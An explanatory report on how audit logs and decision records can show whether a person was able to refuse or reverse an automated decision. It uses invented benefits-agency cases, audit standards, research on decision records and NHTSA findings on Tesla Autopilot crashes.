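# Audit records as evidence that a person could refuse an automated decision

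## What is a refusal pathway, and what does it mean to verify one afterwards?

Public agencies, employers, insurers and online platforms use software to make or recommend decisions about people, such as who keeps a benefit, which applicant gets an interview or which driver loses an account. Often the decision passes through a member of staff before it takes effect, and when it turns out badly, the organisation says that this person could have refused it. Usually the only way to check that claim afterwards is to examine records.

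A *refusal pathway* is a way for a person to reject, stop or reverse an automated system's output, or for someone affected by the output to demand a human decision. Verifying a pathway afterwards means working out from records, perhaps years later, whether it was available in a particular case and whether anybody used it.

### The two people who can refuse

The person who could refuse an automated decision may be its reviewer or operator, such as a caseworker, a doctor or the safety driver in a test car. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) lists powers such a person might have: correcting a result, rejecting an output, approving continued operation or stopping the system. It also calls for auditors to distinguish people who only review from people who can intervene, and both from people with final authority. Job titles hide this difference, since a "reviewer"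 who can comment on a file but cannot stop the decision letter from being sent has no refusal pathway.

The other is the person the decision affects. Under archived guidance from the Biden White House, this person should be able to opt out of the automated system in favour of a human alternative, where appropriate, and to get timely reconsideration by a human when the system errs or the person wants to contest the result. If the human overrules the system, the new decision must be "effectively enacted", which means that staff enter it throughout the system and undo the effects of the old one. The guidance's examples include an unemployment benefits system in Colorado that required applicants to own a smartphone to prove their identity. No human alternative was readily available, and many people went without benefits.

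*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which is about diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, applies one test to patients and clinicians, which is whether either can stop the system's output from taking clinical effect without human review. This is a good question to ask before buying a system. When checking afterwards, it helps to examine the two pathways separately because they leave different records. A reviewer's rejection is normally recorded in the organisation's own case system. An affected person's demand may begin with a phone call or a letter, and the only surviving record may be one that the person kept. A good appeal route also doesn't make up for a reviewer who could not reject anything, since the appeal usually starts after the harm.

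### An invented case

Suppose a benefits agency has software that recommends ending people's benefits, and one reviewer can approve or reject each recommendation. At 09:00:00 the software recommended ending benefits in case 4471. The recommendation appeared on the reviewer's screen at 14:10:05. The reviewer approved it at 14:10:17, and the notice to the recipient went out at 18:00:00.

If the recipient complains, the agency will probably reply that a person looked at the case and could have rejected it.

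### Exercised and available

A pathway was *exercised* in a case if a person used it. It was *available* if a person with authority, information and enough time could have used it in that case, and it would have worked. In case 4471 the reviewer approved, so nobody exercised the reviewer's pathway, and the agency's reply depends entirely on whether that pathway was available.

Exercising a refusal is an event, so if the reviewer had clicked "reject", a decent system would have logged it. A refusal that was available but not exercised leaves no such event to record. For example, two reviewers in different offices might both approve everything they are given on the same afternoon. The first has permission to reject, the button works, and a rejection would cancel the letter. An administrator withdrew the second reviewer's permission that morning, and the button would return an error, but nobody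 sees the error because nobody presses the button. The two approval logs would be identical, even though only the first reviewer could have refused.

In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues more generally that a record can settle a yes-or-no question only if its contents determine the answer. Whether a human was able to intervene depends on two facts. One is the *authority state*: who had permission to refuse, and whether that permission was in force at the time. The other is the *intervention window*, the time between a person first seeing an output and the last moment at which a refusal would still stop it. A bare log of actions contains neither. Janssen claims only that such facts are necessary, since a record that includes them may still be incomplete or false. He has planned an experiment with expert panels but reports no results. This part of the argument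 hardly needs them, because if the same log fits both offices, no expert can tell from the log which office it came from.

Sources differ on how far a system's settings, which list a working reject button, prove that a person could refuse. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) accepts that a configuration can show what an agent, meaning software that carries out tasks by taking its own actions, could do, but holds that only the record of a run shows what it did. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (Han, 2026) is stricter, holding that a registry of tools shows that a tool exists, but not whether a given caller could use it in a given run. The stricter view seems right for human reviewers, because what they are permitted to do can differ greatly from what happens in practice.

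Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers had formal authority to override the sorting. But according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when or how to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A list of user permissions from those years would presumably show that every adviser had a working override, including those forbidden to use it.

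The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: a means of intervening, the relevant information, the agency to override, and "fitting intentions", roughly a real commitment to reducing the risk. The first three affect whether a reviewer could refuse, so they are part of availability as defined above. Intentions are not, because a reviewer who would never have refused anything may still have been able to. A manager's ban does reduce availability because it takes away authority, and a hopeless workload does so by taking away time. Fear is an intermediate case. The White House guidance mentions a patient who went without pain relief because hospital software had confused her medication history with her dog's. Even after she found out why, her doctors were afraid to override the system. Whether that pathway was available depends on what the doctors had to fear,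 which few systems log.

The fact that someone used a refusal pathway does not guarantee that they could refuse. A reviewer can click "reject" on a letter and it can still go out.

### A control as stated, as built and as operated

Auditors have a long-standing way of handling claims like the agency's. They call any procedure meant to prevent or catch errors a *control*, and they separate what an organisation states about the control from what it has built, and both from what it can show to have operated. Take the sentence "all outputs are subject to human review". An article on the legal-commentary site Mondaq dissects a nearly identical one, of a kind that it finds in AI policies, vendor responses and contracts. (Some laws also require human oversight, which gives organisations a further reason to write such sentences.)

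As stated, the control is a vague promise. "Subject to" could mean that a person reviews every output, or only that a person may review any output they choose. The sentence leaves out who reviews, what that person sees, how long they have, and whether they can reject an output without penalty.

The control as built consists of the screen, the queue, the permissions, the staffing and whatever holds the letter back until somebody decides. *Deficiencies in Design, Implementation, or Operating Effectiveness*, from the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes two ways the control can fail at this stage. Its design is deficient if it would miss its objective even when everybody operates it as designed, for example because the review screen opens only after the letter has been sent. Its implementation is deficient if the control doesn't exist or the organisation hasn't put it into operation,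 as when an agency designs a sound review step but never switches it on.

The control as operated is what happened on the day. *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for audits of US listed companies, requires an auditor to determine whether a control works as designed and whether the person performing it has the "necessary authority and competence". The standard ranks the ways to test this from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough to show that a control is effective. A supervisor's assurance that reviewers always felt free to reject automated decisions would therefore not, by itself, satisfy an auditor of financial controls, and there is no good reason to accept it for benefits decisions.

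The Mondaq article's term "operating control" can mislead because it refers to the mechanism as built. The article treats evidence that the mechanism operated as a separate layer.

The audit method is also limited as evidence about a single case. Auditors judge a control over a period, and under the PCAOB standard a control can be effective without working every time. An auditor could therefore properly conclude that human review at the agency was effective last year even though it failed in case 4471.

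### The records, and what can be wrong with them

Evidence of operation means records, and people use the words for them loosely. The examples below imagine what the agency might hold.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event log | A time-ordered list of what a system did, usually written automatically | A line reading "14:10:17, approve, 4471" |
| Decision record | The record of one decision: what the decision was, who made it, on what material, under which rule | A page naming the reviewer, the income documents and the benefit rule |
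| Audit trail | All the logs and decision records from which someone can reconstruct a decision | The software's log, the reviewer's page and the mail room's dispatch list |
| Independent record | A record written by a party or system that the audited party does not control | The postal company's receipt for the notice |
| Integrity | Nobody has altered the entries since they were written | The approval time is the one the system first wrote |
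| Completeness | Every event that belonged in the record is there | A click on "reject" that produced an error has its own line |
| Fidelity | What the record states about the decision is true | The page names the reviewer who decided, and no colleague was using that login |

An event log is often all that an organisation has, and sometimes that is enough. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) reserves the decision record for matters that people could not settle by inspection or by mechanically applying an agreed rule. Where nothing was unsettled, Brandes argues, there was no decision to record and an ordinary log will do. An agency that keeps only a log therefore cannot easily defend itself by pointing to a reviewer's judgment, because on Brandes's account a matter that needed judgment also needed a decision record.

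A record can have integrity without being complete or faithful. A cryptographic signature can show that a log's entries are the ones its keeper signed, but, as Zhao and colleagues point out, no field in a log reveals an event that nobody wrote down. Fidelity is even harder to establish, because a check that reads only the record gives the same result for a true record and a false one of the same form. Brandes therefore concludes that establishing fidelity takes something from outside the record, such as the documents it cites or a second record whose writer the decision-maker does not control. A record can have all three properties even if the decision was wrong, and a faithful record of a bad decision is useful because a later reader can find the mistake in it.

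### Supported, contradicted, undecidable

A claim checked against the records has three possible verdicts. Han gives the most exact definitions, for claims that a system broke one of its rules, and they also apply to other factual claims. Let W be the set of all complete histories that fit the records, where a complete history includes any events that no log captured. The claim is *supported* if it is true in every history in W, *contradicted* if it is false in every one, and *undecidable* if it is true in some and false in others. (Han calls the last two "ruled out" and "unknown".) For the two offices above, the claim that the reviewer could have refused is undecidable from the log of approvals alone.

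Here is how the verdicts would fall on a simpler claim, that no benefit ended in March without a person's prior approval:

- Supported: an independent and complete list of March terminations matches, one for one, reliable records of earlier approvals by a person.
- Contradicted: one genuine termination has no approval in an approvals log that is complete for the period.
- Undecidable: one termination has no approval on file, and the approvals log for that day is lost.

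Zhao and colleagues, whose rules these examples follow, show that a single exception can disprove a claim about every action, while supporting the claim requires evidence that would have revealed any exception. Similarly, under the PCAOB standard, it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is not operating effectively than to conclude that it is.

The lost log matters because, in Han's phrase, "a missing record is not a record of absence". When records are lost, more histories fit the ones that remain, so a settled verdict can become undecidable, but it cannot turn into its opposite. Even when the verdict is undecidable, losing the log may itself be a failure of record-keeping, whatever happened that day, and somebody still has to decide whether the uncertainty counts against the agency or the recipient.

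The verdicts are of little use when the claim is vague. Zhao and colleagues would have the parties fix the policy, the actions and period, the records and who writes them, and the decision rule before anyone looks at the evidence. "A person could have said no" leaves all of these unspecified. A testable version for case 4471 would state that, after the recommendation appeared at 14:10:05 and before the notice went out at 18:00:00, the reviewer had permission to reject the recommendation, had the information and time to judge it, and could have stopped the notice by rejecting it.

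Critics of the agency will cite the twelve seconds before the approval as evidence of rubber-stamping, while its defenders may point to the nearly four hours between the approval and the notice. Do the four times alone support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable?

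## What must a record contain to show that a person refused?

The four times in case 4471 leave the agency's claim undecidable, since they do not show whether the reviewer had permission to reject. When somebody did refuse, there is more to go on, since a refusal leaves entries in the systems it passes through. A click on "reject" is only one of these. To show that a person refused and that the refusal worked, the records have to establish five events:

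1. The system presented the output to a person.
2. An identified person rejected it.
3. The system that would have acted on the output received the rejection.
4. The action did not take effect.
5. Nobody reissued the action later without a new decision, and no system did so automatically.

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) give a method for working out which records to keep. They split an automated decision process into steps and identify the records each step needs so that somebody else can review it. A process that keeps such records is *reviewable*. The idea comes from English administrative law, in which courts mostly consider whether a public body reached its decision properly, and seldom whether the decision was right. The framework runs from the decision to buy a system through to later audits of it, because Cobbe and colleagues argue that problems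 often start outside the model, for instance in the purpose people use it for. This was their objection to much of the research at the time, which aimed to make models explainable.

Two of the paper's recommendations apply directly to refusals. Organisations should record what actually happens when people use the system, because daily practice tends to differ from written procedure. They should also log the actions that carry out a decision, such as sending a letter. The paper warns against recording everything, because investigators would have too much to sift through and the records would become a privacy risk. It leaves record formats to later work, so the fields in the next table are this report's own application of the paper's method to refusals.

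### The fields, and what is lost without them

| Event | What to record | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Output presented | Case number, software version, time, a copy of what was on the screen | Which recommendation the reviewer saw, and on what information |
| Output rejected | Reviewer's identity and role, the exact output rejected, time, reason | That someone with authority refused this output, when, and why |
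| Rejection received | A receipt from the system that would act, with case number and time | Whether the rejection arrived while it could still stop the action |
| Action did not take effect | The resulting state in each system that acts on the decision, such as letters and payments | That the refusal worked |
| Action not reissued | The decision behind every later notice in the case, and a complete list of notices for a stated period | That the refusal lasted |

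A case number alone does not identify what the reviewer saw. If the software recalculated the case, two recommendations share the same number and may rest on different income figures. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a design for software that checks compliance with the EU's AI Act, therefore flags logs that lack a usable link to the system's version. Its mandatory fields also include a reference to the input, the output and the operator's identity, but no field records whether a rejection took effect.

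A record must state what the person rejected. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) gives an example record about why a piece of equipment failed. The reviewer rejects one argument on file, adds another, and authorises a tag that blames a damper linkage. The only entry marked "reject" refers to an argument, not to the system's answer. Only the scores show that the reviewer also overturned the answer the system had favoured. A sensor fault leads at first, by 0.91 to 0.84, and then drops to −1.02. The record also identifies a snapshot of the evidence, which helps only as long as somebody keeps the snapshot. The reviewer's actions have sequence numbers but no times, so the record shows their order but would not show whether a rejection had met a deadline.

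A refusal is still a refusal if no reason is recorded, but without one nobody can tell whether the reviewer judged the output wrong, clicked by mistake, or sent the file back because a page was missing. *Human review*, audit advice from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, calls for a log of every time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, with the reasons, and for a record of what the reviewer considered.

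Reasons are also the hardest field to get right. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records that software writes automatically from those that need a person to enter something. Reasons are the second kind, so a tired reviewer can type the same phrase, such as "not appropriate", over and over.

When the reviewer wrote the reason also matters. US courts distrust reasons that an agency gives only after its decision. Brandes applies this idea to decision records in general, because a reader cannot tell a late but accurate explanation from a rationalisation. One of his automatic checks flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision, but it works only if the record's creation date is accurate.

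### Received, acted on, and sent again

The gap between receiving an instruction and carrying it out is an old problem in computer networking. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes how the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, sent back an acknowledgement whenever it delivered a message. This was of little use to applications, because a lot could still go wrong at the destination after the message arrived. A useful acknowledgement had to state whether the request had been carried out, and only the receiving program could send that.

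For the benefits agency, proof that a refusal worked therefore has to come from the mailing and payment systems, not the review screen. It also helps if the mailing system writes an entry when it cancels a notice. Otherwise the agency has to infer the cancellation from the notice's absence from the dispatch list, which works only if the list is complete.

The same paper explains why a cancelled action can still go ahead. When a reply goes missing, a program may send its request again. The network treats this as a new message, so only the application can recognise it as a duplicate. In the agency, a mailing system that restarts after a crash might resend the day's whole queue, including a notice cancelled by a reviewer.

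The software might also run again the next morning on the same wrong income figure and produce a new recommendation. This doesn't necessarily override the refusal, because a reviewer may look at the new recommendation and approve it for good reasons. To distinguish a newly approved notice from a reissue of the rejected one, each notice has to identify the decision that authorised it. A notice that identifies no decision, or only the recommendation the reviewer rejected, is a reissue. The claim that a notice was never reissued also needs an end date, because no record can establish it while the case remains open.

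### Case 4472

Suppose the agency's software prepares a notice with every recommendation, and the mailing system sends each queued notice at 18:00 unless it receives a cancellation first. Case 4472 appears on the reviewer's screen at 14:19:05. The reviewer notices that the software has counted one payslip twice and rejects the recommendation at 14:22:40, giving that as the reason. The case system saves the rejection and sends a cancellation, but the cancellation doesn't reach the mailing system. At 18:00 the mailing system sends the recipient a notice that the benefit has ended.

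What an investigator can conclude depends on which logs survive:

- With the case system's log alone, the records support the claim that the reviewer refused. Whether the refusal worked is undecidable, although the word "rejected" beside the case number makes it look settled.
- Suppose the transfer log also survives and shows that the connection timed out. The second claim is still undecidable, because a time-out can also occur when the cancellation arrives and only the reply is lost.
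- The mailing system's log shows a dispatch at 18:00, which contradicts the claim that the refusal stopped the notice.

If the agency has lost its mailing log, the recipient may still have the letter.

Ordinary logging rules would not catch the failure. *AU-3*, Tarleton State University's version of a widely used US government security control, requires audit records to establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of whoever or whatever was involved. The case system's entry can meet all of these requirements. The event was a rejection, it happened at 14:22:40 in the case system, it came from the reviewer's workstation, the system saved it, and the entry names the reviewer and the case. All of this is true, but the outcome recorded is only that the system saved the reviewer's click.

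A refusal pathway is available only if using it would have worked, so the reviewer in case 4472, oddly, used a pathway that was not available. An agency that looks only at its case system would still count the case as a refusal, and might well cite it as proof that its reviewers can refuse.

Saltzer and colleagues describe a similar case at MIT. Programmers there knew that the network checked data on every hop between machines, so they assumed files would arrive intact. But nothing protected the data inside the machines along the way. One of these machines developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million, and over time it corrupted parts of an operating system's source code. The owners had to repair the files by comparing them by hand with old listings. The paper recommends comparing what left one end with what arrived at the other. For the agency, that would mean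 matching the day's rejections against the notices in the queue shortly before 18:00.

The failure would be less harmful if the mailing system held each notice until an approval arrived, because the same broken connection would then leave the notice unsent. Some justified notices would go out late, which would cost the agency some money, but a wrong notice can leave a recipient unable to pay the rent.

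### When the affected person asks for a human decision

The recipient in case 4472 now has a letter ending a benefit that a reviewer decided to continue. To show that this person could get a human decision, and got one, the records must establish a shorter chain of events: the notice was delivered, the agency received a request, a human made a decision, and the agency changed the outcome or upheld it with reasons. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), covers most of these steps. The guidance applies to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so an agency with effective reviewers would fall outside it, but anyone checking that agency's appeals would still need much the same records.

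A dispatch entry shows only that a letter was sent, so the record also needs evidence that it was delivered. The agency should also keep a copy of the letter, because the guidance expects organisations to explain how to challenge a decision when they give it. Without the copy, nobody can tell whether a person who never objected had accepted the decision or did not know they could object.

The record should include the date the organisation received the request. Under the guidance, an organisation must act on a request within one month of receiving it, and can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several. Without the date of receipt, nobody can show that the answer was late. The record should also include how the request arrived, because people often ask by phone.

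The ICO wants the human reviewer to have authority to alter the decision and access to all the relevant data the system used. It also advises organisations to record how that person reviewed the case. Spot checks do not count as this kind of review, because the person affected did not ask for them. The record therefore has to refer to the request that prompted the review.

The record must state whether the agency changed or upheld the decision. If the agency upheld it, the record must also give the reasons, because the person needs them to take the matter further. If the agency changed it, the agency faces the same problem as in case 4472 and has to show that the payment system restarted the benefit.

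Existing rules for logging requests can require less than this. California's privacy regulations, in the text that Prighter reproduces, allow a business to keep its records of consumers' requests as a simple log, which must contain the date, nature and manner of the request, the date and nature of the response, and the basis for any denial. The log need not name whoever decided, so it could meet the rule even if software had answered every request. It also need not show whether the business did what it promised. This may be enough for privacy requests, but an agency that used the same format for benefit appeals could not use the log to prove that a human had decided anything.

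### Ten questions for the record of a decision

A complete chain of events shows that a refusal happened and took effect, but an outsider cannot learn from it whether the refusal was justified or how to dispute it. Brandes therefore proposes a format for the record of a single decision, which Cobbe and colleagues left open. Under Cobbe and colleagues' approach, an investigator usually gathers information from several stages of the process. Brandes wants an outsider to be able to understand the decision from one record, which the decision-maker writes when making the decision.

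He calls a decision record *sufficient* if it is true and a reader with only the record and the items it cites can explain, bound, re-derive, and challenge the decision. Bounding a decision means seeing what people may and may not rely on it for. When a decision rests on judgment that nobody can repeat, the record may say so.

Brandes derives ten questions from these uses by a removal test. He imagines a record that answers nine of them and asks which use fails for want of the tenth. Here are the questions, with invented answers for case 4472:

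| Question | Answer in case 4472 | Uses that need it |
|---|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | The software: income is above the limit | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| Why was this not already settled? | Two payslips might record one payment | Explain, bound |
| On what material did the decision rest? | Both payslips and a bank statement | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| Who or what decided? | The named reviewer | Explain, challenge |
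| Under which rule, and how applied? | The income limit, counting each payment once | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| What status resulted, where, and for how long? | Benefit continues until the yearly review | All four |
| What does the status not establish? | That the recipient will qualify next year | Bound |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | Income stays below the limit | Bound, challenge |
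| Can anyone re-derive it, and which parts not? | The sum, yes; the judgment about the payslips, no | Re-derive |
| On what grounds, and where, can someone challenge it? | New income evidence, to the review supervisor | Challenge |

Brandes does not claim to have proved that ten questions are enough, and he has not tested whether readers do better with such records than with ordinary ones. Case 4472 also shows that none of the questions asks whether anybody carried the decision out. The reviewer could answer all ten truthfully at 14:22:40, and the notice would still go out at 18:00. The question about what must stay true comes closest, and an agency could use it to note that the rejection depends on a working link to the mailing system. But a sufficient record in Brandes's sense covers only the decision, so an agency would need the separate logs that Cobbe and colleagues recommend to record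 the decision's effects.

### Valid records that answer nothing

Software can check some of this automatically, and Brandes's most useful results concern how little such a check establishes. He separates four properties of a decision record:

- *Conformance* is whatever a generic automatic check can decide, such as whether the required fields are there and whether the dates are consistent.
- *Adequacy* means that the answers are specific enough for the four uses, which takes a reader to judge.
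- *Fidelity*, as before, means that the record is true.
- *Merits* concern whether the decision was right.

A sufficient record needs adequacy and fidelity, but not merits.

To see what automatic checks detect, Brandes made 164 defective copies of three invented records, each with a single defect. Schema validation, a standard test of whether a file has the required structure, caught all 51 copies from which he had deleted a required section. It missed the other 113, in which he had emptied an answer, removed a field that only a particular kind of decision requires, or made two parts of the record disagree. Brandes warns that the result of 51 out of 164 depends on how many defects of each kind he chose to make, so it does not estimate how many faults validation would find in real records. He also wrote three further checks, which caught the remaining defects, as he had designed them to.

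His single examples are stronger evidence, because one counterexample is enough to show that a valid record can be worthless. He emptied one record as far as the schema allowed, leaving blank all 19 fields he checks for answers to the ten questions, and it still passed validation. In another test, he falsified the record of a disputed labelling decision by changing a divided vote to a unanimous one. The falsified record also passed his own three checks and read normally. Only a comparison with another system's log would have exposed the change.

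People falsify records, but nobody has a good measure of how often. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people, recruited online, who work with algorithmic systems. Of these, 23 reported that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. Some of those employees simply lacked the computer skills, but one respondent described colleagues who made mass changes to information to meet performance targets and reversed them after the audit.

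Brandes also examined real records. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must give users a statement of reasons when they remove content or restrict an account, and must send a version without personal data to a public database. He drew 25 statements from 25 platforms, including Reddit, Airbnb and Twitch, nearly all from a single day in November 2026. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked its grades, but there was no independent human coder, so the counts that depend on judgment are less reliable. In 18 of the 25, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule the platform cited, even though the database has a field for that explanation. On a stricter reading, the count was 24. One platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty", which passes an automatic check for blank fields. An agency that makes its reviewers'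 "reason" box compulsory can expect some entries like this.

None of the 25 statements in Brandes's sample included information on how to challenge a decision. The statements were entries in a public database that has no field for this information. The law requires it in the notices that platforms send to users. Brandes did not examine those notices, so his sample cannot show whether the platforms told people how to appeal.

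## How can records show that refusal was possible when nobody refused?

When a reviewer approves every case, there is no rejection to trace through to its outcome. Evidence that the reviewer could have refused then has to come from records of who held which permissions, what else was waiting in the queue, and whether the reject button worked when someone last tried it. Little of this would normally be in an individual case file, so anyone checking the claim has to look elsewhere.

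### What a log of actions leaves out

The two offices described earlier had identical approval logs, although only one of the reviewers could have refused. Those logs fail Janssen's requirement that a record's contents determine the answer. The requirement applies to questions about particular events, and not to matters such as fairness, which depend on many decisions at once. He argues that a record needs two features to meet it:

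- *Typing* means labels that place recorded events in the category the law is concerned with. A line reading "file sent" does not establish that protected data left the organisation, unless the record also classifies the file as protected and the address as external.
- A *relation* is the link between events on which the answer depends, such as where a piece of information came from, or whether a permission was in force when somebody used it.

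Janssen's main example is a company with two software agents. One is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and the other is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. Every read and every message is permitted, but a list of them does not show whether anything from the documents reached the desk.

"Was a human able to intervene?" is a question of the same kind. A bare log, as Janssen defines it, records that an action happened, when it happened, and whether the rules allowed it. The line for 14:10:17 therefore shows that the system accepted an approval from the reviewer's login. It doesn't show whether the system would have accepted a rejection (the authority state) or how long the reviewer had to make one (the intervention window). If the agency recorded every click and scroll, it would know more about what the reviewer did, but still not what would have happened if the reviewer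 had clicked something else.

Janssen's criterion is necessary but not sufficient, and the argument for it is less substantial than its formal presentation suggests. He defines the bare log as one that lacks the relevant facts, so of course nobody can read them off it. He accepts that the criterion would be trivial if organisations' logs already contained these facts. He also states that a record always needs both a relation and labels, but his supporting table adds only a relation for the question about intervening and only labels for the question about data leaving. It seems safest to treat the criterion as a checklist.

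Janssen's planned experiment would test whether the gap matters in practice. Three panels of practitioners would answer the same questions about the same cases, and could answer "cannot determine." One panel would get the bare log, another the log plus a graph of where information came from, and the third a record with both labels and relations. If the panel with the bare log did as well as the panel with the full record, the criterion would be false or trivial. Janssen had not recruited anyone when he published the paper.

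For case 4471, the agency's claim comes down to five conditions. The last column gives invented examples of evidence that would contradict each one:

| What must have been true | Where to look | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer had permission to reject | A dated history of permissions | An administrator withdrew the permission at 08:30 |
| The reviewer was free to use it | Job description, targets, managers' messages | An order to approve everything in the queue |
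| The reviewer had the relevant information | A copy of the screen and the documents it linked to | The payslips were missing from the system |
| There was enough time | Times of presentation and dispatch, the queue, the staff rota | Far more cases than the staff on duty could read |
| A rejection would have stopped the notice | Tests of the whole route, a list of changes to it | The link to the mailing system was down all afternoon |

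### Who had permission, and when

A list of permissions printed a year later shows who could reject recommendations when it was printed. The investigator needs a record of each grant and withdrawal of permission, with its time and the cases it covered. Janssen's test for an authority that somebody used is whether it was valid at the moment of use. When nobody refused, there is no such moment, so the permission must have been in force for enough of the intervention window to be useful. In case 4471, if an administrator withdrew the reviewer's permission at 14:30, the reviewer had about twenty minutes to refuse, however late the notice went out.

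Sharma and Shah (2026) propose a design for systems of AI agents in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*. They distinguish authentication, which identifies an actor, from authority, which defines what the actor may do. They want every delegation of authority to carry its scope, its expiry and a link to the authority it came from. Otherwise, they warn, a trace may contain every call a system made without showing which delegation each call relied on. Offices have a similar problem when one reviewer covers for another. The covering reviewer signs in under their own name and appears correctly in every log, but the only evidence that they could reject their colleague's cases may be an email from a manager.

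Software that allows overrides is not enough evidence either, because managers can prohibit them, as the Polish advisers' managers did. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, suggests other documents to look for. Its questions include whether the reviewer's task description explicitly mentions overriding the system, and whether reviewers have a formal way to halt the whole system over a suspected fault without risk of reprisal.

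An agency can easily produce a task description, but may be slower to produce a message in which a manager told staff to ignore it. Investigators should therefore also ask what happened to reviewers who had previously rejected recommendations. In its earlier report, the EDPS observes that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. Records of reprimands for mistaken rejections would be good evidence of this fear and its cause.

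### How long the reviewer had

The intervention window is a subtraction:

*intervention window = last moment at which a refusal would take effect − moment when a person first saw the output*

For case 4471, this is 18:00:00 − 14:10:05, which is 3 hours, 49 minutes and 55 seconds, or about 230 minutes.

The window for refusal opens when the recommendation reaches the reviewer's screen, because nobody can refuse what they haven't seen. The software made its recommendation at 09:00, but the five hours before it reached the screen don't count. The window may also close before the notice goes out. If the mailing system locked its queue at 17:30, a rejection at 17:45 would have come too late, and the window would be 200 minutes. The approval at 14:10:17 does not shorten the window, which is the time the reviewer could have taken.

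So far, this favours the agency. The twelve seconds look like the reviewer's own choice, since nearly four hours were available.

Now suppose the same reviewer had 200 cases that afternoon, all due by 18:00. That leaves an average of 69 seconds for each case. If a proper reading takes six minutes, the 200 cases required 20 hours of work, and the agency would have needed six reviewers instead of one to finish on time.

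The agency could truthfully reply that the reviewer was free to spend six minutes on case 4471, but it could not give the same reply to all 200 recipients, because one person could have read at most 38 of the files properly. Unless something marked case 4471 as doubtful, the reviewer had no reason to choose it over the others. If the system held cases still unread at 18:00 until the next day, the reviewer could have spent six minutes on each file and left the rest. If the notices for those cases went out anyway, every extra minute spent on one file was taken from another recipient's.

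The six-minute figure also needs evidence, because the whole argument depends on it. A figure from the agency's training manual, or from timing experienced reviewers, is better than one that somebody produces after a complaint. It must also fit the task, since, as the EDPS points out, confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. In case 4472, the reviewer found the double-counted payslip in 3 minutes and 35 seconds. This suggests that a reviewer can catch some errors in less than six minutes, but that time is still about three times what each case would get if the afternoon were divided equally.

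Showing that reviewers could have refused requires workload and staffing records as well as the case record. An investigator needs the list of cases waiting for each reviewer, their deadlines, the rota, absences, and any other duties during the shift. The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and rest periods after demanding decisions. The investigator can compare a written quota with the queue, though a quota of 200 cases a shift would only confirm that the workload was too high. The time reviewers spend on each case is separate evidence, and a short review does not by itself show that the reviewer had no more time.

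### Autopilot and the last second

A driver has only seconds to refuse an automated decision, and people can disagree about when that time starts. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to supervise it throughout. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2022), examined sixteen crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had struck emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact.

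In Streetsblog SF's *Fed AV Crash Report Underscores How Little We Know About Robocar Safety* (2022), Phil Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, explained that engineers normally make a car override functions such as cruise control a split second before a collision, while leaving emergency braking on. Some safety advocates took this as an attempt to evade liability, but switching off late would not keep a serious crash out of the regulator's data. According to NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022), manufacturers must report such a crash if driver assistance was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. This rule is sensible for anyone who designs a log, because a log that recorded only who was in control at the moment of impact would name the driver in many of these crashes, which would be accurate but badly misleading.

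A driver using Autopilot can brake or steer at any time, so the intervention window opens when the hazard comes into view. In the crashes with video, NHTSA found that the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of 8 seconds before impact, so the figure of less than one second does not measure that window either.

The window also closes before the impact, because a car takes time to stop. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 miles an hour) that can slow by 7 metres per second every second needs about 64 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at its original speed. The speed and braking rate are assumptions, not NHTSA's figures. The driver therefore has to brake at least 2.1 seconds before the car would otherwise hit the obstacle, which leaves 5.9 of the 8 seconds to notice the hazard, realise that the car is not going to react, and press the pedal.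 A driver who waits for Autopilot to hand over control has waited too long to stop in time, and braking could then only soften the crash.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 109 crashes in which a Tesla ran into something in its path. An attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds in 59 of them, for between two and five seconds in 42, and for less than two seconds in 8. In 82% of the 135 incidents for which the regulator could identify the driver's response, the driver braked less than one second before the crash or not at all.

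By these numbers, many of the drivers had time to refuse and could have done so by braking. But NHTSA also found that Autopilot's warnings had not kept drivers' attention on the road, even though the drivers in these crashes had passed Tesla's checks on their engagement. In the eleven crashes from the 2022 analysis that had detailed data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, and none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Autopilot also resisted when drivers tried to steer, and its automatic steering switched off if they persisted. NHTSA thought this could discourage them from taking part in the driving.

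Janssen's typing requirement addresses this problem. The car recorded pressure on the steering wheel, and the monitoring system labeled it as attention. Someone who later relied on that label would conclude that the driver was supervising the car and let the crash happen.

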